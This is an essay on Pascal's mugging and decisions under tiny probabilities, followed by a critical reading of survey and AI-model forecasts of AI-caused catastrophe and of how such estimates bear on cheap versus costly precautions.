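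Yudkowsky worried that even if bigger threats are less believable, their probability doesn't fall fast enough to offset the greater harm. In the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is, and "3^^^^3" takes only a few symbols to write. The threatened harm can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

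Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with the philosopher Blaise Pascal as the victim. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. He gives a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet, so Pascal's expected gain is

1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days

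and he hands it over. A lower probability wouldn't have saved him, because the mugger names the reward after hearing the probability and can always add zeros.

Pascal had reasoned better earlier in the conversation, when he gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times the contents. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise is never a better deal. The mugger succeeds only once Pascal agrees to give promises of every size the same probability.

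### The devil's tickets

It is hard to find a general rule that refuses the mugger and still gives sensible advice elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

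| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | under 1 in 10^21 |

Every swap looks like a good one, yet someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

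- It is reckless, which means that it recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous.
- It is timid, which means that it sometimes allows a person to turn down an unlimited increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- It is non-transitive, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

In the proof, if a ranking isn't timid, raising the prize enough makes each swap an improvement. If the ranking is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which is reckless. *Summary*, Francis's short account of the paper, gives everyday examples of both extremes. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow from a loan shark for a party because a lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

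A theory that is timid about saving lives has to reject some clear improvements. Timidity still seems the obvious choice, and a person can justify it by saying that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra years add almost nothing. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version would save 10,000 lives instead, except that 1 percent of the time that it pays out, it would save only 999. This is clearly better, and so is each further change that multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and a 90.1 percent chance of saving nobody. In some series like this, a timid theory ranks the last raffle below the first, because no number of lives makes up for the lower chance of saving anyone, so it has to reject at least one of the changes.

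An upper limit on value also makes local decisions depend on distant events. If enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, the universe's total value would be close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find that implausible, but they don't endorse reckless theories either, which rank even the smallest chance of an infinite reward above every finite benefit.

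### Following expected value or ignoring tiny chances

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts recklessness in moral decisions, which it calls "fanaticism". In its main example, a donor can spend 2,000 dollars either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on research that might one day allow infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value would favor the research even if its chance of success were 1 in 10^100.

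The main objection is that this lets someone die in exchange for almost certainly nothing. Although Wilkinson takes that objection seriously, he argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. For example, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. But his own opening argument also relies on intuition. It assumes that a vastly larger prize can always make up for a very slightly lower chance of winning, as with the devil's tickets, and he concedes that some people will find it easier to reject that assumption than to accept fanaticism. He puts more weight on arguments that people who reject fanaticism may have to let facts about distant events, such as those in ancient Egypt, affect their choices today. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) likewise argues that rejecting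 fanaticism in every case conflicts with three very plausible principles.

Wilkinson's own later paper, *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, raises another difficulty. It argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined, because the possible outcomes are so extreme that their probability-weighted sum doesn't settle on any number. Someone who ranked options by expected value alone would then have to say that no real option is ever better than another.

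Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, takes the opposite approach and treats very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons is that people live only once and don't make enough decisions for extreme long shots to be likely to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so the long shots can average out across all their decisions. That reply works for moderately small probabilities. But if 8 billion people had each made a 1 in 10^100 bet every second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one had won would be below 1 in 10^72. Wilkinson's reply would require vastly more decision-makers, and he thinks it plausible that there are infinitely many.

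The main objection to Monton's threshold is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, illustrates this with a game. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million, and a machine picks a whole number between −1 and 2 million at random and pays the player that many dollars. The player can lose at most 1 dollar and wins about 1 million dollars on average. But each number has about a 1 in 2 million chance, so a person who ignores every outcome less likely than the threshold ignores them all and sees no reason to play.

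Seatbelts raise the same problem. Someone who ignores risks below 1 in a million would ignore the risk of dying on any single trip, but not the risk over a lifetime of trips. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a 2025 defense of thresholds, recommends judging the habit of wearing a seatbelt rather than the decision on each trip. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that a person who ignores small risks will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, even if choosing the safer option has no downside.

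Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the threshold. It lines up the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. In the game above, it would drop two numbers from each end and recommend playing. But under this rule, a modest prize with a probability just above the threshold still beats any prize, however large, with a probability just below it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that result and groups similar outcomes before applying the threshold. It concedes that this approach fails for a gamble with 2 million equally likely prizes, each 100 times the size of the last, because no two prizes are similar enough to group. There is also no agreement on where to put the threshold, and *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* notes that this question has received little attention.

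### Ordinary reasons to reject an argument

Every known rule for handling extremely small probabilities has serious problems, but many real arguments from small probabilities fail for reasons that both Wilkinson and Monton could accept.

The estimate may be much smaller than its margin of error. Bostrom's Pascal had no evidence to distinguish a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion from 1 in 10 trillion or 1 in 10^30. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that rounding to zero is sometimes reasonable when the evidence is too coarse to support a tiny number. Choosing among many such estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 projects have no effect on the risk of extinction, but random errors scatter the estimates of their effects around zero. A donor who picks the highest estimate will always get a project that looks excellent.

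A probability isn't suspect just because it is small. "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian" (Lewis, 2023) cites work that puts the chance of one vote deciding an election at between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters, which is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million when there are 10 million voters. The estimate comes from a model of how elections work, and the stakes are limited by the number of people the result affects.

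The precaution may also carry risks of its own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulators to act against any possible serious harm even when the evidence is uncertain. Since regulation can also cause serious harm, he argued, the principle forbids both acting and not acting. Delaying a new drug, for example, protects patients from unknown side effects but leaves others untreated. If a precaution removes a fraction e of a risk p but adds a new risk q of equal harm, it helps only when ep is greater than q. Removing a 1 in a million risk makes things worse if the method has a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing the same disaster.

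This objection doesn't apply to the weaker principle that uncertainty alone doesn't justify postponing cost-effective protection. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the precautions don't create comparable dangers.

Sometimes the same reasoning supports the opposite act. Readers of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the mugger might kill the people because he was paid, or spare them because he wasn't. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan make the related argument that a tiny chance of a great reward can be discounted when there are many similar possibilities that nobody has mentioned. Another reader objected that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the possibilities don't cancel exactly, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake even a minute imbalance would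 decide the matter. But that objection assumes that what is known about ordinary people also applies to a being with magic powers, and that the imbalance favors paying. A homeowner has much better evidence that a flood barrier will reduce flooding rather than worsen it.

### A trillion dollars for one chance in a thousand

The most common gap in these arguments is an assumption about how much the precaution would reduce the risk. One online post in favor of AI safety work values human survival at 1 quadrillion dollars or more, based on the size of the world economy. At that value, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth 1 trillion dollars. The post concludes that anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 1,000 should be willing to pay 1 trillion dollars to fight it, which assumes that the spending would eliminate the risk.

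The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the money removes the whole risk. Under the break-even rule, a precaution is worth at most epL, and the post leaves out e.

| Share of the risk removed | Chance of extinction afterward | Most the precaution is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | $1 trillion |
| 10% | 0.09% | $100 billion |
| 1% | 0.099% | $10 billion |
| 0% | 0.1% | Nothing |

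Even in the first row, a precaution that costs 1 trillion dollars only breaks even, so a cheaper way of removing the same risk would be better.

The value placed on survival isn't the weak point. One quadrillion dollars is about 125,000 dollars for each person alive, less than a hundredth of the value of a statistical life that US regulators use. Someone could defend a larger L and get back to 1 trillion dollars with a smaller e, but they would still need evidence that the spending reduces the risk at all. The sizes of L and p can't provide that evidence.

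### Inferring safety from uncertainty

Some people make the opposite mistake and argue that because nobody can know what a new technology will do, it will probably be fine. In 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, named this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in response to a post about AI by the economist Tyler Cowen. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a huge alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

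The inference from "nobody can tell what will happen" to "it will be fine" fails because the conclusion is a confident prediction. A person who really can't tell what will happen has no grounds for putting the chance of disaster below 1 percent. There are good arguments for a low probability, such as that people have feared many past technologies that didn't end the world. But that argument relies on knowledge of a base rate, and critics can dispute whether the reference class is the right one.

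Uncertainty doesn't justify a high probability either. Someone who divides the future into "extinction" and "no extinction" and gives each an equal chance gets a 50 percent chance of extinction. Adding a third category, such as "survival under the control of AI", lowers that to 33 percent, even though the person has learned nothing.

### Is AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

The term *Pascal's mugging* applies only when the stakes are very high and the probability is very small. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term notes that people sometimes use it for any argument with high stakes, whatever the probability.

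Lewis suggests, conservatively, that nobody should dismiss a risk above 1 in a million as a Pascal's mugging. He thinks 1 in 100 is definitely not a mugging and 1 in 10 billion plausibly is. His evidence is that people routinely guard against risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million and regard this as ordinary prudence. Pilots, for example, rehearse for engine failures throughout their careers, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours and engine failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than 1 in a million flights. Lewis accepts that some safety measures may not be worth taking, but says a person has to do the calculation to find out. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000 has a reason to give it less priority than someone who puts it at 10 percent, but not a reason to ignore it.

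Lewis's line is less helpful to an individual donor judging the difference their own contribution makes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill for a conservative estimate that spending 1 billion dollars on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional, a 10-dollar donation reduces it by 1 in 10 trillion, which is well into the range that Lewis finds suspicious. The post's solution is to judge the donation as part of the collective effort, as with a single car trip or vote. That seems right when many people are contributing, but the case for donating then depends on whether the whole effort works.

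In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) tries to show that the case for precaution needs to assume little. He argues that humanity will eventually develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a reasonable person should see at least a 1 percent chance of this happening within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even slow progress could gradually take control away from people. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which precautions to take.

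Chappell's 1 percent is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it causes a catastrophe. If it had a 10 percent chance of causing one once it arrived, these numbers would give an overall risk of 0.1 percent, which is still 1,000 times Lewis's threshold.

A commenter on Chappell's post argued that even 1 percent was too high, because the chance for any given decade should start far lower and because language models lack abilities that superintelligence would need, such as noticing what they can't do and learning it efficiently. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much likelier to arrive in a decade of surprising progress than in a typical one. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which gives Chappell some support but doesn't show that AI will soon have the abilities the commenter listed. Even if the chance of arrival were 0.1 percent, a 10 percent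 chance of catastrophe would make the overall risk 1 in 10,000, or 100 times Lewis's line.

The commenter's other objection was that AI safety already gets plenty of attention, and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. If he is right, e in the break-even rule is close to zero, and a higher probability wouldn't make the research worth funding. This is a better objection than calling the argument a mugging, and Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to answer it.

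Yudkowsky thinks that people worried about extinction shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities at all. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with faulty seatbelts. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the description "tail risk" because they think superintelligence built with today's understanding would predictably kill everyone. Readers may well think they are overconfident, but that is a disagreement about how high the probability is, and the puzzles about Pascal's wallet have no bearing on it.

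### Telling 1 percent from one in a trillion

Five questions help to separate a risk that deserves a calculation from one that exists mainly because someone has named a large number.

1. What limits the size of the harm? A flood can't destroy more than the basement contains, but a mugger can add zeros without any new evidence.
2. Could an observation change the probability by a factor of ten? For asteroid 2024 YR4, a few more days of telescope observations did far more than that. It is hard to think of anything that would move the mugger's chance from one in a trillion to one in 10 trillion.
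3. Does the figure survive an allowance for model error? A 1 percent risk usually does, but one in a trillion usually doesn't, even when people offer it as reassurance.
4. Could side effects cancel the benefit? Halving a 1 percent risk removes half a percentage point, and a one in a billion side effect hardly matters. If the original risk is one in a trillion, the same side effect does at least 1,000 times more harm than the precaution prevents.
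5. Does the argument still work if only people alive today count? A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion means 80 million expected deaths. A one in a trillion chance means 0.008, and at 13.7 million dollars per life, removing it would be worth about 110,000 dollars to the whole world. Anyone who wants to spend more than that has to argue for the value of future generations.

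## Reading current estimates of AI catastrophe

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 was 1 in a million. In a 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. These estimates are compatible because they cover very different events and deadlines.

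People often use "p(doom)" as an informal name for their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, but they mean different things by it. Anyone comparing two estimates needs to know which event each one covers, the deadline, any conditions it depends on, and who gave it.

### The same catastrophe by different dates

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked in three projects about nearly the same event, an AI-caused global catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The figures from the 2022 tournament come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, and the AI models' figures come from a dashboard described below. All the figures are medians.

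| Who answered | Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2026 | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026 | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, 2026 | No assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Experts, 2022 | No assumption | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | No assumption | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

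Much of the spread in estimates comes from their different deadlines. The 2026 experts' estimates of 5 percent by 2100 and 0.3 percent by 2030 both come to about 0.07 percent a year, though the first sounds far more alarming.

The assumed speed of AI progress matters about as much. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The institute summarizes the difference in risk as roughly fivefold. That fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Quoting the 10 percent without its condition gives a figure twice the experts' overall estimate.

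Readers can also weight the scenarios by their own view of AI progress. Someone who thinks the rapid scenario has an 80 percent chance, and treats the slow one as the only alternative, gets an estimate of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 percent by 2100.

The gap between the scenarios doesn't show how much safer the world would be if governments slowed AI down. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander illustrates the problem with the example of an election. Voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so forecasters may expect a worse economy "if the Democrats win" even if Democrats do the economy no harm. Rapid AI progress might likewise be more common in worlds where rival governments distrust each other, and those worlds could be dangerous for other reasons too.

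The choice of respondents can affect an estimate more than anything else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, some chosen because they were worried about AI and the others because they weren't. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent.

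For the same reason, the drop from 12 percent in 2022 to 5 percent in 2026 isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried. The two figures come from different panels, and many of the 2022 experts had ties to effective altruism.

Extinction is a much narrower category than global catastrophe. In 2022, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among experts. Each figure was at most a quarter of the same group's median for AI killing 10 percent of people.

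### Smaller disasters

Estimates for less extreme events are far higher. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

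Both expert groups thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the experts' 62 percent by one quarter gives roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031. This figure is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

The superforecasters' 70 percent shows that a person can expect serious harm from AI and still doubt that it will kill hundreds of millions of people. Some forecasters in the survey expected smaller disasters to lead governments to adopt protective rules before anything on that scale could happen.

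Another way to narrow the question is to ask about one kind of harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. That rose to 1.5 percent if language models gain several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Because the experts gave both figures, a reader can see that they attribute about 1.2 percentage points a year to AI.

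### The Delphi study and its 18 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) seems much more pessimistic. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

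For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Assuming organizations and governments add no further safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe and how the chance of catastrophic harm changes if governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

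| Risk | No further safeguards | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures, because the categories overlap and the outcomes are probably correlated. An AI-designed bioweapon, for instance, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest of the actual estimates, about 21.5 percent.

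They also write that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The figures are means, so a few very worried experts can raise them a lot. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly over the five levels would put 20 percent on "catastrophic". Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists in AI risk may be less well calibrated than practiced forecasters.

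The word "catastrophic" covers very unequal harms here. At the $13.7 million per life that US regulators use, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,300 deaths, so the financial threshold is over 100 times lower than the threshold of a million deaths. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. AI causes only part of that crime, and experts may not have added up losses in this way. But some of the probability clearly belongs to outcomes that would not end civilization.

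Even so, the Delphi figures are hard to reconcile with the institute's survey. The institute's experts implied about a 16 percent chance by 2031 of an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower threshold for deaths. The Delphi experts gave each of four separate risks a higher probability than that by 2030. Intangible harms, which the institute's question left out, may explain some of the gap, as may the choice of experts.

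Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, says in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks at this level intolerable. If the experts are right, a 10 percent chance over five years is about 2 percent a year, some 100 times the limit that Britain's safety regulator sets for an accident killing 50 or more people. However, that limit applies to one industrial activity rather than a technology used worldwide, and regulators compare it with risks that engineers have modeled.

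The study also has no baseline for what would happen without AI. In a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they would hardly change, AI may not have increased the danger much. For example, a cyberattack that would have happened anyway may now involve AI.

The institute's survey allows a rough answer for global catastrophes. In the slow scenario, the experts gave 2 percent for AI and attributed about 30 percent of the total risk this century to it, which implies a total of about 7 percent. In the rapid scenario, they gave 10 percent for AI and 15 percent in total. Other causes account for about 5 percent in both scenarios, so these experts apparently see AI as adding to the existing risks, not just as a factor in them.

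### Forecasts by AI systems

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to AIRO, each model does its own web research each week and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

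The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, at launch, the models' forecasts put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.01 percent within 12 months and 12.3 percent by 2100. These forecasts imply that the annual risk peaks at about 0.3 percent between 2031 and 2050, then falls by half. The forecast for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 was 1.5 percent from Opus 5 and 7.5 percent from GPT-6 Astra.

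AIRO's median for 2100 is more than twice the human experts' 5 percent. AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on short-term questions, but that is weak evidence for preferring their figure because, as Alexander points out, nobody has shown that their skill extends to long-range forecasts. Models that search the web can also find the published human estimates, so agreement with those estimates wouldn't be independent confirmation.

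AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improves faster than expected. When each model assumed a high score for the best AI system six months ahead, the forecast risk of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Newer models may have improved, but a benchmark to measure that was still in preparation.

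### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any estimate of extinction risk from AI. They say a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify doing so, and that nothing supporting these estimates could persuade a skeptic. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to giving one-off events a probability. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they wrote that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. Narayanan advises the panel behind the institute's 2026 survey.

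One way to persuade a skeptic of a probability estimate is to count similar past cases, as insurers do for car crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human extinction caused by AI has no such reference class. In their view, animal extinctions and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has tried to supply a reference class anyway. In *Forecasting AI Overview*, he describes starting from data on historical catastrophes and extinctions, as forecasters do in other areas, and then adjusting for what is particular to AI. This answers the objection that there is nowhere to start, but not the more important objection that the estimate depends mostly on the adjustment, which two careful people can make very differently.

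Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and we have no comparable theory of either. Splitting the risk into steps, as Carlsmith did, lets critics see which assumption they reject, but the probability of each step is still a judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right to me on this point, and none of the replies really answers them.

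Current estimates of AI catastrophe rest on judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or less. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people "cut the charade of quantification" and state their fears in words.

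Going back to words would hide the disagreement without removing it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader can't tell whether "negligible" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. They point out that people misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan offered 15 percent as an optimist's figure, which is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. But that misunderstanding was noticed only because she gave a number. The objection still holds only for presentation, since a guess printed to two decimal places looks like a measurement. The Delphi study's warning about belief and frequency partly addresses this problem, if people who quote the study repeat the warning.

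Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't replace an explanation for an estimate of a tail risk, because it can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates such risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts with the log score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

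Those numbers are so large because only one forecast in 100 involves a probability below 1 percent, and luck on the other 99 hides the difference. A test of only rare events needs far fewer forecasts, by the rule of three, so it could in principle detect exaggerated tail risks, at least down to about 1 in 1,000. But a forecaster who passed such a test on power cuts or border clashes might still be wrong about AI.

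Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. They add that the log score penalizes a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens so severely that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range.

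The argument about scoring is weaker than the argument about who responds. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely to be the right figure. The best report under the log score is their average, 0.505 percent, which is near the high end. That is also the right probability to use in the break-even rule, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated the estimate. The selection of respondents is a real problem, and more forecasts from the same circles won't fix it. The estimates could also be too low, since forecasters have often underestimated AI. Narayanan and Kapoor set that possibility aside because, in their view, the people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

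### What the spread of estimates shows

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), draws a similar lesson from the disagreement. Predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", she writes in a passage quoted by the Irish Times. The article contrasts a 2023 forecast with one from 2022. In the first, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the second, superforecasters gave a 2.1 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100.

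Part of that contrast comes from the extra century, since 30.5 percent by 2200, spread evenly over time, is about 15 percent by 2100. That is still seven times the other estimate, and for a worse event, so adjusting for the different dates doesn't answer Véliz's objection. The writer Richard Hanania notes that expert estimates of extinction in one 2022 chart range from 0.1 to 100 percent, and concludes that outsiders have no consensus to defer to. That is a good reason not to adopt any one median, but it doesn't justify settling on a low figure. Véliz doesn't treat all the predictions as equally empty, since she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

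Her other objection is that panic over the forecasts increases risk, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to anyone who promises safety. She also notes that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. This matches the Delphi experts' view that the public is among the most vulnerable groups and that developers and governments are the most responsible. Even accurate forecasts wouldn't answer the worry about panic, because it is about the effects of publicity.

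Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what p(doom) figures are for. He says some predictions are small talk and others are bids for attention, which can distract people from nuclear war or pandemics. He adds that even an accurate forecast may leave out what a decision-maker needs to know, and retells the story of a mainframe company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether people would want that power in mainframes or laptops. He doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

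Harford's objection is strongest against a single headline figure. Surveys that ask about particular harms, as the biosecurity one did, give a government a better idea of what to prepare for. AIRO also forecasts losses small enough to observe, and Harford allows that these might be informative about larger ones. He reports that its 2050 figure for a global catastrophe is under 5 percent, down from 6 percent at launch, so anyone quoting the dashboard should include the date.

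### Cheap precautions and costly ones

People most often defend these probabilities by arguing that policy decisions require them. Robert de Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that people implicitly forecast what is likely to happen whenever they make a decision. A government that takes no precautions against AI is acting as if the risk, or the benefit of acting, is too small to matter, and writing down the probability at least lets others dispute it.

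This answers anyone who thinks that refusing to estimate is neutral. Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, in which they argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. He asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can forecast that risk. But their main concern was whether estimates of the risk are good enough to justify costly restrictions, and showing that inaction also depends on a guess doesn't make those estimates any better.

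Whether a better estimate is needed depends on the precaution. Suppose a global catastrophe would kill 800 million people. If each life is valued at 1 million dollars, far below the American figure, the loss would be 800 trillion dollars. The costs and effects in this table are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and safety research | $8 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
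| A long halt to AI development | $40 trillion | 50% | 10% |

Every median for 2100 in the first table, from 2 to 12.3 percent, is above 0.1 percent, so people who accept any of them can agree on the research. Someone who thinks the true figure is probably 1 in a million should agree too if they give at least about a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent. Consistent with this, Hadshar reports that the 2022 superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra 10,000 dollars among existential risks, although their median for extinction was only 0.38 percent.

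The estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point for the halt, so whether the halt is worthwhile depends on whether one uses 2 or 12 percent. A comment on Hanania's article says that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies, which is true of the research but not of the halt.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept policies that make sense across a range of estimates, so they disagree with the forecasters less about precautions that impose little burden than the tone of the debate suggests. The two sides disagree mainly about burdensome restrictions, where the probability matters most. Both would also need evidence that a precaution works. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts which measures would reduce the risks, and without that information the 1 percent and 50 percent in the table are also guesses.

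An estimate can also be low because forecasters expect governments to act. In the institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If that expectation helped lower the experts' estimate to 0.3 percent, a government that cited the estimate as its reason not to act would remove one reason the estimate was low.

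## Stating a low-probability belief about AI risk

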